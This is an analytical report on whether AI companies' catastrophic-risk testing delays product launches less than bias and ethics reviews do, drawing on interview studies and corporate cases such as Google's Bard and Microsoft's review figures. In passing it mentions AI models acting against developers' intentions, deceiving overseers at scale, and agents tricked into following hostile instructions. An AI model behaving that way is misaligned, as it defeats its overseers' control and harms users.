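# Does catastrophic-risk work delay AI products less than work on present harms?

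## The critique and how it can be tested

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) employ people to look for harm their products might do. Near-term harm work deals with harms that AI products do to people now, such as bias, loss of privacy, false information and harm to vulnerable users. For example, staff might check whether software that sorts job applications marks down women. Catastrophic-risk work deals with very large-scale harms, such as help with biological weapons, major cyberattacks, or AI systems that act against their developers' intentions. A typical task is to ask a new chatbot for help growing a dangerous virus and judge how far a beginner would get with the answers.

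Critics of the industry say that companies welcome work on catastrophic risk because it does not delay their products, and resist work on present harms because it does. If the critics are right, a company's spending on catastrophic risk is poor evidence of how careful the company is.

Researchers often call the two fields "AI ethics" and "AI safety", or "near-term" and "long-term". In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, the mathematician Häggström (2024) points out that it is confusing to call an event "long-term" when many leading experts think it may happen this decade. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) object to "near-term" because bias and discrimination will be around for the foreseeable future, and because the word can make the people who work on them sound short-sighted. The type and size of the harm separate the two kinds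 of work better than the date does, though part of the critique depends on the date.

### How companies check their products

An ethics review is a company's internal check of a product or contract for bias, unfairness or other social harm. Members of a responsible-AI team usually carry it out or advise on it. A privacy review examines how a product collects and uses personal data. The law requires some privacy reviews, and companies run others by choice. The two kinds of review can overlap. *Minimum Viable Ethics* (Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer, 2024) describes ethics teams that add their own checklists to the privacy review because product teams already have to go through it.

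A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Developers have published such policies since 2023. A capability threshold is the level of dangerous capability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards or a halt.

Ethics and privacy reviews usually cover a single product or feature, whereas a catastrophic-risk framework applies to a model that may underlie dozens of products. A hold on a model can therefore delay far more products at once than a hold on a feature, even if it is much shorter.

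### The argument in four steps

Set out as an argument, the critique runs as follows.

1. Near-term harm work asks for changes to products that are about to ship.
2. Catastrophic-risk work concerns future systems, and so costs current launches little.
3. Companies keep the work that costs little and remove the work that costs much.
4. The standing of catastrophic-risk work in AI companies therefore reflects commercial convenience.

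Steps 1 to 3 are claims about what companies do, and can be tested against cases. Step 4 is an inference about motive, and the first three steps are not enough to support it. Executives may fund catastrophic-risk work because they believe in the danger, or because governments and large customers ask for it. Even if the work delays products little, that would not show that executives fund it for that reason.

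Step 1 has the best support. Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. They found that ethics work was at risk of being left undone if it might stall a launch or take too much time. Colleagues on product teams were mostly friendly, but one interviewee recalled their usual answer as "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Another, a former engineer, said that sometimes no vice-president would defend an ethics team that got in the way of a launch.

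The same interviews also weaken step 1 a little. Product teams often consulted the ethics staff late, after training a model and just before releasing it, when any change had to be rushed. Ethics staff who joined at the design stage reported good experiences, and their suggestions could shape the product without disrupting a deadline. So part of the delay comes from late consultation, and companies could remove that part without dropping the work. An interviewee in trust and safety also said that product teams often expected fairness fixes to make their models less accurate, but that he did not find this in practice.

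Ahlawat and colleagues, who interviewed 26 people in the United States, found similar conflicts over features and deployment timelines, which ethics staff had little authority to win. The staff made progress when they could present a request as regulatory compliance or product quality. Concerns that fitted neither description tended to stall. Work is being sorted by convenience here, much as step 3 describes, but within near-term harm work. A company can keep the convenient part of its bias work and drop the inconvenient part without favouring catastrophic risk.

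Both studies describe ethics staff in the early 2020s, but neither compares them with people who test models for catastrophic risks. The studies therefore provide no evidence for or against step 2 or the comparison that step 3 relies on.

### Who holds which part

The critics make different arguments, and few mention launch dates. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, comes closest to making the full argument in a 2023 essay for Undark. He was responding to a one-sentence statement, signed that May by many technology executives, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Calo wrote that drawing attention to a hypothetical threat takes "far less sacrifice" than dealing with the harms AI already causes. He expected action on extinction risk to consist of vague white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic computer science labs. He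 also observed that the stock market had recently rewarded technology companies for laying off many of their privacy, security and ethics staff.

That covers steps 2 and 3, and much of step 4. But the sacrifice Calo had in mind was staff and money. He did not say that near-term harm work delays launches or that catastrophic-risk work doesn't. He thought most of the signatories were sincerely worried, and that market forces also played a part.

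Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) made the most direct statement of step 2 in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper for the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch. They wrote that longtermist ethics, which gives great weight to the far future, "conveniently focuses on risks that don't threaten current business models or investor returns." They reason that a company loses nothing in the near term whether or not AI stays under control, because profits continue if it does, and if it doesn't, humanity dies out and profits no longer matter.

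This reasoning is about how much a catastrophe would harm the company, whereas step 2 is about how much the precautions delay its products. A test that a model must pass before release takes the same number of weeks whether or not the danger is real. The paper also dates from September 2025, before a relevant case. In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the general release of a model called Mythos because of its hacking ability, as Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* recounts. One case does not refute step 2, but anyone who asserts it now must say which years it covers.

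Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a former Google employee, is perhaps the best-known critic of talk about extinction. In a May 2023 Fast Company interview, *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*, she argued that such talk distracts people from "what's real on the ground" and from a handful of corporations' control of the technology. She came nearer to step 3 when she spoke about leaving Google, where she had organised staff against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for Google to build machine vision for military drones. "You don't mess with the money like that and not get pushed out," she said. Google says she chose to leave.

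Her remark supports the general idea that companies punish costly dissent. But it concerns a labour campaign against a contract, and she did not go on to say that catastrophic-risk work leaves launches on schedule, so the timeline claim cannot be attributed to her on this evidence.

The same caution applies to the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna. Their complaint in Scientific American in 2023 was about regulators' attention. They wrote that corporate AI laboratories justify their posturing with research reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". In their later book, as Horgan summarizes it in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School*, they treat doom scenarios as a clever type of hype, since a machine that might kill everyone must be very powerful, and the public must then trust its makers to keep it in check. Calo made a similar point about marketing.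 Critics also often cite Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020, but it is relevant to step 3 rather than step 2, as a possible example of a company removing inconvenient work.

Bristow and colleagues gathered complaints from both fields, including one that combines the two halves of the critique. Some researchers on algorithmic harm say that companies penalised them for raising it, and that the same companies now often invest in the AI safety field's concerns, or at least pay lip service to them. Bristow and colleagues report this complaint without testing it. They do argue themselves that talk of existential risk benefits technology companies by bringing publicity, recruits and investment, and by letting companies appear keen on regulation while avoiding rules for ordinary products. Companies could gain these benefits even if catastrophic-risk work often delayed launches.

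### The distraction claim is a different claim

Most of the statements above amount to a distraction claim, that talk of extinction takes attention and resources away from present harms. The timeline claim is that work on present harms delays products and catastrophic-risk work does not. People often treat these as one claim, but either could be true without the other.

The fullest argument for the distraction claim rests on scarcity and does not involve product launch schedules. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, 2023) argues that governments pass only so many laws a year, academics have limited bandwidth, and funding has to go to the problems that society prioritizes. Making extinction a global priority would, on this argument, leave less legislation, research and funding for workers' livelihoods, privacy and biased decision systems.

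Häggström showed that scarce attention does not by itself mean that AI safety gains at the expense of AI ethics. That would follow if the total attention paid to AI's effects on society were fixed. But alarm about extinction could increase the total, and some of the increase may spill over to AI ethics, which could end up better off. Whether the total is fixed or grows is an empirical question, and he pointed to early attempts to answer it.

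One, a forum study from late 2023, compared government policy, web searches, the social-media followings of AI ethics advocates and foundation grants before and after that spring's wave of publicity about extinction. It also drew a comparison with environmentalism. Häggström reads the results as pointing quite clearly to a net gain in attention and resources for AI ethics over the rest of the year, though too much else was happening to draw firm conclusions about cause. In an early experiment, people who had first read about AI safety concerns also showed more support for tackling problems in AI ethics.

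*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports a later, larger experiment that tested whether doomsday accounts of AI lower people's concern about harms such as bias. In a post quoted in *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, Hoes said that the sample was 10,800 people and that participants consistently put current threats first. The University of Zurich said in its announcement that awareness of present threats persisted even when people faced apocalyptic warnings.

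This is decent evidence against the distraction claim as it applies to public opinion. It is weaker evidence about regulators and funders, because the forum study had only rough proxies for them, covering a few months. It doesn't test the timeline claim, because none of these studies measured a company's decisions. Suppose public concern about bias rose throughout 2023 while technology companies cut the staff who worked on it. The distraction claim would look false and step 3 would look true. The opposite result is also possible, if regulators focused on extinction scenarios and neglected privacy while the companies' own catastrophic-risk tests delayed one model after another.

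### Which outcomes to count

Testing the timeline claim requires evidence about launch conflicts, which are cases where safety or ethics work delayed, restricted, changed or stopped a product, or would have done so if managers had not overruled it. A launch conflict can end in six ways.

| Outcome | What happens |
|---|---|
| Veto | The company drops a product, feature or contract before launch. |
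| Delay | The company launches later than it had planned. |
| Restriction | The company launches to fewer people or in fewer places, or with some functions switched off. |
| Change | The company alters the product because of a concern, whether or not the date moves. |
| Withdrawal | The company pulls a product or feature that people could already use. |
| Overruled objection | Staff object, or a test turns up a problem, and the company launches anyway. |

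One case can have several outcomes. Anthropic gave Mythos to selected corporations, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, so that they could develop defences before the public had access. This delayed public access and restricted the early release to those corporations. Counting the delay and the restriction as two conflicts would inflate the total.

Overruled objections can count both for and against the critique. If managers cut short a catastrophic-risk test to keep a launch date, that is evidence against step 2, because a test that didn't threaten the date would not need cutting short. But it also supports the suspicion behind the critique, that companies put the schedule ahead of safety whenever the two conflict. A count of delays alone would miss such cases and make catastrophic-risk work look less disruptive to business than it is.

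A company may withdraw a product because its own reviewers had warned about it, because a regulator ordered it to, or because users were angry. All three show that a present harm can lead a company to withdraw a product, but only the first shows that the company's internal work on near-term harms can bring about a withdrawal.

### Why the record is hard to read

Vetoes mostly stay secret, because a company has little reason to announce a product it decided not to build, and staff who know about it often cannot talk. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 professionals to get 25 interviews. Many refused, citing non-disclosure agreements, legal advice or privacy, and four of those who agreed would not let the researchers record them. The best ethics work may also be the hardest to detect, because a reviewer who changes a design in its first week does so before the product has a launch date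 that could be delayed.

Companies are probably more secretive about vetoes over present harms than about delays over catastrophic risk. Disclosing a veto over racial bias is embarrassing because it reveals that the company had built something biased, whereas a delay over dangerous capability can be good publicity because it suggests to customers that the model is powerful. Frontier developers also publish system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for a new model, but ethics reviews have no equally regular public record. A count based on published cases is therefore likely to understate near-term harm work relative to catastrophic-risk work, though by how much is unknown.

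**Stated reasons may hide others.** A company that lacks computing capacity, or whose product is not ready, may prefer to describe a delay as caution. A product manager can also accept a fairness fix and record it as a quality improvement. One of the ethics workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed very rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics", and told product teams that she was there to help them make a better product. Changes she won may never be recorded as ethics work. The reasons for departures can also be disputed. Whittaker and Google, for example, disagreed about whether she left by choice or was forced out.

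**It is hard to measure how long a review delayed a product, because nobody can observe when the product would have shipped without it.** Software is also often late for ordinary reasons. Companies have this problem too. An intern at a firm that depended on user engagement said he looked for proof that the firm would lose more money by leaving its platform alone than by slowing it down. He compared the task to predicting the future, and saw no such proof while he was there.

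Even a full list of delays would not show how often a given kind of review causes one, because the total number of reviews is unknown. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody implemented. That figure is a share of auditors, so it does not measure how often recommendations are rejected. The 80% includes any auditor who had one recommendation out of fifty rejected, along with any whose clients rejected all of them.

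The comparison depends on whether we count total delays or the share of reviews and tests that cause one. Suppose a company carries out 1,000 ethics reviews in a year, 20 of which delay a launch, and tests 10 models for catastrophic risks, delaying 2 of them. The ethics reviews caused ten times as many delays, but each catastrophic-risk test was ten times as likely to cause one (20% against 2%). A critic and a company spokesman could each cite an accurate figure that supports their side.

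### Time and money give different answers

"Delays products more" can mean more weeks or more money. The figures in the following example are invented.

A hypothetical company plans a photo feature that would bring in $2 million a week. Its ethics reviewers find that the feature works badly for people with dark skin, so the company delays it for 104 weeks and forgoes 104 × $2 million, or $208 million, in revenue. The company also has a flagship model that would bring in $100 million a week. Tests suggest that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, so the company delays it for 4 weeks while engineers add safeguards and forgoes 4 × $100 million, or $400 million.

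| Invented case | Weekly value | Length of hold | Forgone revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo feature, held over bias | $2 million | 104 weeks | $208 million |
| Flagship model, held over biological risk | $100 million | 4 weeks | $400 million |

The bias review caused a delay 26 times as long as the catastrophic-risk test did, but the delay from the catastrophic-risk test cost nearly twice as much. Delaying the flagship by about 15 days would have cost as much as the photo feature's two-year delay.

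The cost ranking is also fragile, because it depends on how much of the forgone revenue is permanently lost. If half of the flagship's sales in those four weeks come later instead, the loss falls to $200 million, and the bias review is again the more expensive of the two. If a rival uses the four weeks to sign up the company's best customers, the loss could be far above $400 million.

Money is in principle the better measure for testing the critique, because step 3 is that companies respond to cost. In practice, outsiders can often find out how late a product was but rarely what it would have earned, so most of the available evidence measures delay in weeks. That evidence should not be read as a ranking by cost, especially when it compares a small feature with a company's main model.

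### Borderline cases

Some launch conflicts don't clearly concern either catastrophic risk or present harms, and the answer could depend on which category they are counted in. The sensible test is what harm the company or the objectors feared at the time of the decision, and how large a single incident could be.

Cyber misuse is the hardest case to classify. The hacking ability already exists, and the victims would be people using today's software, so the risk has little in common with the distant hypotheticals critics had in mind in 2023. But one incident could bring down hospitals or power supplies across a country. Holding back a model because of its large-scale hacking ability, as with Mythos, therefore belongs with catastrophic-risk work, while a fix that stops a chatbot from writing phishing emails belongs with near-term harm work.

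Voice-cloning software imitates a real person's speech from a recording. Its usual harms are fraud and impersonation, which affect one person or family at a time. These can add up to a great deal of damage, but no single incident is a catastrophe. A company that holds back a voice-cloning tool is therefore working on present harms, even if it mentions elections among its reasons.

Persuasion can fall under either kind of work. Häggström noted in 2024 that OpenAI's programme for tracking dangerous capabilities had persuasion as one of its four main categories. Loi and colleagues list emotional manipulation of users among the immediate risks that they say research on existential risk causes people to neglect. A delay counts as near-term harm work if the concern is a chatbot that manipulates lonely users, and as catastrophic-risk work if the concern is a model that could deceive its overseers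 at scale.

Cyber cases matter most because a hold over cyber risk can apply to a company's most valuable model. Mythos is evidence against step 2 if these cases count as catastrophic-risk work. They could instead count as near-term harm work, because the danger is present and the victims are current users. The delay would then fit step 1, and step 2 would have one fewer counterexample. A result that holds under both classifications deserves more trust than one that depends on either.

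## Bias and ethics reviews before a launch

In 2017 Microsoft set up a committee to review the ethics of new AI services, and Google and IBM did the same in 2018. The companies admit that before then they launched products such as chatbots and photo-tagging with few ethical safeguards, and dealt with misuse or biased results in later updates. In Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), the heads of AI ethics at the three companies described products and contracts that their committees had rejected or delayed. Their accounts are the best public evidence that an ethics review can stop something a company wants to sell.

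### Vetoes at Google, Microsoft and IBM

In September 2020 a financial services company wanted Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI to other businesses, to help it decide whom to lend to. Google Cloud expected AI-based credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, and it wanted a foothold. In October its ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers voted unanimously against the project. The committee concluded that the system, which would have had to learn from past data, might repeat discrimination against people of colour and other marginalised groups.

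The committee then barred the unit from all deals related to creditworthiness until it could resolve these concerns. It told the sales team that the unit hoped to build credit products someday, once research on unfair bias had advanced enough. One review therefore closed off a whole line of business indefinitely. Nobody outside Google knows what that cost, because the forecast of billions was for the whole market, not Google's share.

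Google Cloud had two such committees, known as Lemonaid and Iced Tea. Kahn (2022), in *At Google Cloud, A.I. ethics requires ‘Iced Tea’ and ‘Lemonaid’*, explained that Lemonaid screened custom systems for individual customers, such as the credit project, while Iced Tea screened general tools that many customers might use. Andrew Moore, who ran AI at Google Cloud, told him that Google had also turned down a customer who wanted software to judge how stressed callers to a support centre were from their breathing rate and tone of voice. Google declined because of the danger of racial or ethnic bias. The unit was also wary of building a tool to check that factory workers were wearing safety equipment. Moore said managers might use the same software to block a union, and a repressive government might use it to track dissidents.

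The Advanced Technology Review Council, a more senior panel of more than a dozen top executives and engineers, covered all of Google. In 2020 it held back new services that infer people's emotions, partly because different cultures associate the same facial cues with different feelings. In 2021 Iced Tea began reviewing a service Google had released in 2015 that sorted photographs of people by whether they showed joy, sorrow, anger or surprise.

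Microsoft had already developed software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample when its Sensitive Uses panel began debating it. The software might restore speech to people with impairments, or help someone fake a politician's words. The panel, whose members specialise in fields such as human rights, data science and engineering, debated it for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fully released the software, as Custom Neural Voice, in February 2021. Customers had to prove that the person whose voice they copied had consented, and a team that included specially trained staff had to approve purchases. The debate may have delayed the release by more or less than the two years it lasted.

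Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM to adapt its facial recognition to detect fevers and face coverings. IBM's ethics board, made up of about 20 department leaders, declined. It concluded that manual checks would be enough and less intrusive, because nobody would keep the photographs for an AI database.

Step 1 of the critique is that work on near-term harms involves requesting changes to products that are about to ship. Only the voice software clearly fits. The credit, call-centre and fever projects were customer requests that the companies turned down at the proposal stage, so there was no launch to delay. The companies gave up a contract, or in the credit case a market. That supports the critique's broader idea that work on present harms costs companies money. But a researcher who measured the effect in weeks of delay would score most of these vetoes at zero.

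These accounts also come from the people who ran the committees, at a time when lawmakers in the European Union and the United States were drafting controls on AI, so the companies had good reason to describe cases in which the committee won. Rights activists told Reuters that such committees cannot be truly independent and that competitive pressure limits what they disclose. The interviews do not show how many doubtful projects the committees approved.

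### Limits on selling facial recognition

Six months after IBM's board turned down the fever project, IBM announced that it was ending its face-recognition service altogether. Amazon and Microsoft set narrower limits in June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Amazon announced a one-year pause in police use of its Rekognition software and later extended it until further notice. Microsoft said it would not sell facial recognition to US police departments until there was a national law on its use.

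IBM and Amazon were limiting services that customers could already use, so these decisions are little evidence about reviews before a launch. The two companies also announced the limits within days of each other during national protests, which makes it hard to attribute them to internal reviewers. IBM's earlier refusal may have contributed to its exit from the business, but the only evidence for that is that the refusal came first.

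### The chatbot Google held back

Most ethics reviews concern one feature or one contract, but at Google, concerns about safety and fairness also helped hold back the technology behind what became its main AI product. A Google engineer, Daniel De Freitas, began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project around 2018, the year Google published seven principles for its AI work. Google described the chatbot in a research paper in 2020, and the team asked to release it, at least in a limited form. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager, in Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the AI principles on safety and fairness.

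De Freitas and a colleague, Noam Shazeer, kept pressing Google to let outside researchers use the chatbot, by then renamed LaMDA, and to offer a public demonstration. They also looked for ways to add it to Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Executives let the Assistant team experiment with LaMDA but would not show it to the public. The two men left Google in late 2021 and founded their own chatbot company.

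Google released its first public chatbot of this kind, Bard, in March 2023, about three years after the Meena paper. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and taken the lead in a market that Google's researchers had helped create. If worries about bias and false information caused even half that wait, it was one of the most expensive delays that near-term harm work has contributed to.

It is uncertain how much of the delay the reviews caused. Executives also feared for Google's reputation and for its search advertising, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022. A Google spokesman said that the chatbot had been through many reviews and that the company had barred wider releases "for various reasons". Google also pointed to the gap between a research prototype and a product that people can safely use every day. One setback had little to do with an ethics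 review. In 2022 Google considered releasing a version at its annual conference but, according to the engineer Blake Lemoine, decided against it after his claim that the chatbot was sentient caused controversy inside the company.

### How Google overruled its reviewers on Bard

ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had decided to prepare a set of AI products immediately. The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023) reports that Kent Walker, the company's top lawyer, had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council to drop its usual caution. The council had held back emotion-reading services two years earlier. Jen Gennai, who led the team that reviewed products against Google's AI principles, attended a meeting where Walker told the council's members that AI was now the company's priority.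 She summed up his message for her staff as "What are your concerns? Let's get in line." Some executives said they would still maintain safety standards.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023) reported in January that Google had proposed a "green lane" to shorten its assessment of potential harms, and that Meta employees had shared memos urging the company to approve AI products faster.

Google's release standards also changed. Google scored products on their readiness for release in several categories, and in December 2022 Gennai told her group that some compromises might be necessary. Products still had to score 100% on child safety. On fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, she said that "we might be at 80, 85 percent, or something", according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Google therefore lowered its standard for one present harm,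 bias, while keeping it for another, child safety, and catastrophic risk was not a factor.

Before releasing Bard, Google asked employees to test it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another reported that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third said its scuba-diving advice could cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee wrote in an internal message group, "Bard is worse than useless: please do not launch." Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that the chatbot's answers were contradictory or badly wrong.

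In March two reviewers on Gennai's team submitted a risk evaluation of Bard. They believed that it was not ready, despite its safeguards, and recommended blocking its release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Gennai overruled the evaluation. Two people familiar with the process told The New York Times that she removed the recommendation from the document and played down the severity of the risks (*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*). Google released Bard to some users on 21 March.

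Gennai disputes this. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate. She told The New York Times that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions, and that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Bard should go ahead because it was an experiment. She later defended the decision by saying that Bard was a preview product and that the usual review steps were not typical for such products. An anonymous Google source rejected that explanation in Fox Business' *Former Google employee*.

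The two versions differ mainly on who made the decision and whether Gennai weakened the evaluation. In both, the two reviewers could not block the launch. If Gennai is right about the rules, Google removed that power by calling the product an experiment, even though members of the public could use it.

The objections may still have had some effect. Google said it released Bard as a limited experiment because of its internal debates, and Gennai said further training, guardrails and disclaimers had made it safer. Some employees thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than competing chatbots. The case therefore counts as an overruled objection and, by Google's account, also as a restriction on the release.

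Google has also denied that it rushed Bard out to beat Microsoft. Elizabeth Reid, a Google vice president, testified to this in an antitrust case, and Search Engine Land's *Alternative facts?* treats her claim with scorn. Google announced Bard the day before a Microsoft event about its own chatbot, and Reid's testimony is hard to reconcile with what employees said about those months.

Ten months before Google's reviewers objected to Bard, ethicists and other staff at Microsoft warned in several documents that the technology behind its planned chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken critical thinking. Microsoft launched the chatbot in its Bing search engine in February 2023. The next month a Microsoft executive, Sam Schillace, wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later.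 He added that the first company to introduce a product was sometimes only weeks ahead of the rest. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that experts from across the company had worked on the Bing chatbot and that Microsoft's commitment to responsible AI was unchanged.

Google refused to release a chatbot in 2020 but released one, Bard, in 2023 under the same published principles. The technology had improved by then, and Google says it had become safer and more accurate. But the business risk of waiting had changed much more, because a rival now had a popular product. This fits step 3 of the critique, that companies keep or remove work depending on how much it hurts their business. A count of delays would not include this case, because nobody has reported that the Bard review held up the launch.

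Google's internal rules may also explain why some reviewers succeeded and others failed. Two employees told Bloomberg in 2023 that ethics reviews of products were almost entirely voluntary. The exceptions were research papers, Google Cloud's customer deals and products, and sensitive areas such as biometrics and children, which Gennai's team had to review. The credit and call-centre refusals both came from Google Cloud, where review was compulsory, and in the credit case the committee voted on the deal. The Bard reviewers could only write an evaluation for others to act on.

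### What ethics staff told researchers

Bard was an unusual product in an unusual year, but the two interview studies that first supported step 1 cover a wider range of products, though the companies are anonymous. In both studies, the researchers asked open questions and sorted the answers by theme.

| | Ali and colleagues | Ahlawat and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | 25, lasting 30 to 70 minutes, after about 40 hours of observation at talks and conferences in 2022 | 26, lasting 30 to 60 minutes, from February to July 2023 |
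| Participants | Mostly current or former responsible-AI staff, plus four machine-learning staff with no ethics role | Engineers, product managers, researchers and others who had worked on AI ethics in the past three years |
| Employers | From about 6,000 employees to hundreds of thousands | Eight companies, with 300 to 300,000 employees |
| Recruitment | More than 150 direct approaches, including referrals | LinkedIn, personal networks, online ethics groups and referrals |

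Participants in both groups said product managers hold the power because they control the schedule and the budget. If an ethics worker finds that a dataset is biased, someone has to pay to replace or relabel it. Ali and colleagues found that ethics staff sometimes had to ask product teams to fund this from their project budgets. Product teams could also ignore ethics staff. A director at a large technology company said he had never needed to consult the fairness team, and that ethical problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

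Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed an applied scientist who had joined a major, high-priority launch to help reduce its harms. The team was told that the product would ship in three months and that "it doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The company had well-defined AI ethics guidelines and release procedures, but the staff who took part in its formal review process had no power to change the schedule.

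The same scientist described an argument over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw that function as an exciting selling point, but it accepted the more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system. This case counts as both a change and an overruled objection in the list of outcomes, and it may not have moved the launch date.

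Ethics staff found it much easier to measure a problem than to get it fixed. Measuring does not interfere with a product team's goals, but a fix may take time or remove a feature. One participant's team had built a fairness measure into the system its company used to test product changes, but found it harder to get people to act on the results. Measuring could also be difficult. In one case, the product team did not give ethics staff access to a version that matched what users would see, so the staff had to write their own software to collect the product's outputs.

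Late consultation made the fixes smaller and more rushed. One participant no longer spent much time on recommendations such as collecting new data, and concentrated on fixes still possible at the very end of development. Another estimated that product teams choose a "band-aid" nine times out of ten when responsible-AI staff are not involved. One company added a list of blocked terms before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems at the company. Ethics staff also agreed to spread fixes over several releases, with only the essential ones due before the first.

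These habits matter for step 1 because ethics staff who expect to lose an argument about the launch date ask for something that does not affect it. Their work then causes few delays because they have already conceded the date. A critic could say that the schedule has shaped the ethics work, and a company could say that good reviewers find solutions that fit the schedule. The interviews contain examples of both. Several participants did not want a veto. They thought product managers were better placed to weigh an ethical problem against cost and benefit to users, and saw their own job as informing them.

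One difficulty is that fairness has no agreed passing score. When an interviewee of Ali and colleagues recommended fairness tools to engineers, the engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%. There was often no clear answer and no legal standard. Gennai gave her staff similar numbers in December 2022. A reviewer who has no fixed requirement to point to has little basis for refusing a product manager who asks for a lower score.

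Individual staff also took risks when they pressed for a delay. One former employee of a large technology company said it was risky to be "very loud about putting more brakes on". Another had left a company where he started the AI ethics work, because he expected to have to tell a team to cancel a launch one day and to have no protection when he did.

Legal requirements were the most effective way to get product teams to act. Thirteen of the 26 people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed described taking guidance from legal and policy staff and setting priorities by regulatory risk. One said that if a single lawyer calls something a legal requirement, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement." A product manager said there was "just virtually no way" to get fairness work done when it made the product perform worse and there was no legal risk. Ethics staff briefly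 had more power during a crisis, such as a public scandal, or around an election.

Some participants said that as their teams shifted to legal compliance, they had fewer people to work on problems the law did not cover, such as explaining a system's decisions to its users. Legal backing therefore helps some kinds of near-term harm work more than others, and a finding about legally required reviews may not apply to voluntary ones.

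Both groups of participants were volunteers, which could bias the results in either direction. People who had lost arguments may have been keener to talk, while those in the worst disputes may have signed agreements that kept them silent. Because the companies are anonymous, nobody can check a participant's story against the product's launch date. Ahlawat and colleagues did not recruit from legal or policy teams, although, based on their findings, a company lawyer may be the person most able to stop a launch. They held their interviews between February and July 2023, when companies were laying off technology staff and rushing out generative AI, so the results may reflect a low point for ethics teams.

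Neither study covered staff who test models for catastrophic risk. They might also describe late consultation, fixed launch dates and managers who make the final decision. If so, the interviews would be evidence about how companies treat any reviewer who does not own a product, and would not show that they treat work on near-term harms worse.

### Reviews in 2025 and 2026

Microsoft publishes the most useful figures on how many reviews now take place. Its Sensitive Uses team examines a product if foreseeable use or misuse could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft said in its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) that the team had processed more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them between July 2025 and June 2026. The other 1,450 or so arrived over roughly six years,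 about 240 a year, so the latest figure is nearly double the earlier average. In the same twelve months, Microsoft also reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI features and products before release.

These numbers include the total number of reviews, which the earlier evidence lacked. But Microsoft breaks the Sensitive Uses cases down by technology and industry, not by result. The published figures are compatible with 19 vetoes since 2019, if one submission in a hundred was refused, or with 190, if one in ten was. Microsoft did say in an earlier report on governing AI that it had declined to build and deploy specific applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*.

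The 2,500 generative AI reviews amount to about ten every working day, so most are probably routine. Employees now answer a small set of factual questions about a product, and an automated system directs them to the requirements that apply. Microsoft says this matches the requirements to the risk of each launch, and that the company has added quality checks. As a result, though, a low-risk product may never reach a person who would object to it. Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* distinguishes sensitive uses, which staff must report for further review, from restricted uses, which face specific limits on development or deployment.

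The total also includes reviews that focused mainly on risks other than bias. More than 30% of the recent Sensitive Uses cases involved AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) or similar technology. When the team reviewed Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and schedule meetings, the main risks it identified were harmful content, unreliable behaviour and attacks that trick the agent into following hostile instructions. Bias was a smaller concern, though the finished product refuses to profile people by protected characteristics or to assess an individual employee's performance.

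Microsoft's own case studies mostly describe changes to products that then launched. The *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) describes Smart Impression, which drafts the summary of a radiologist's report. Reviewers worried that it would write conclusions the findings did not support. To meet their requirements, the product team left the feature off by default and required a radiologist to approve each draft before it could be filed. For Copilot Voice, a spoken version of Microsoft's chatbot, the product team added a system that blocks the output if it differs too much from the voices on offer, so that the chatbot cannot imitate a real person.

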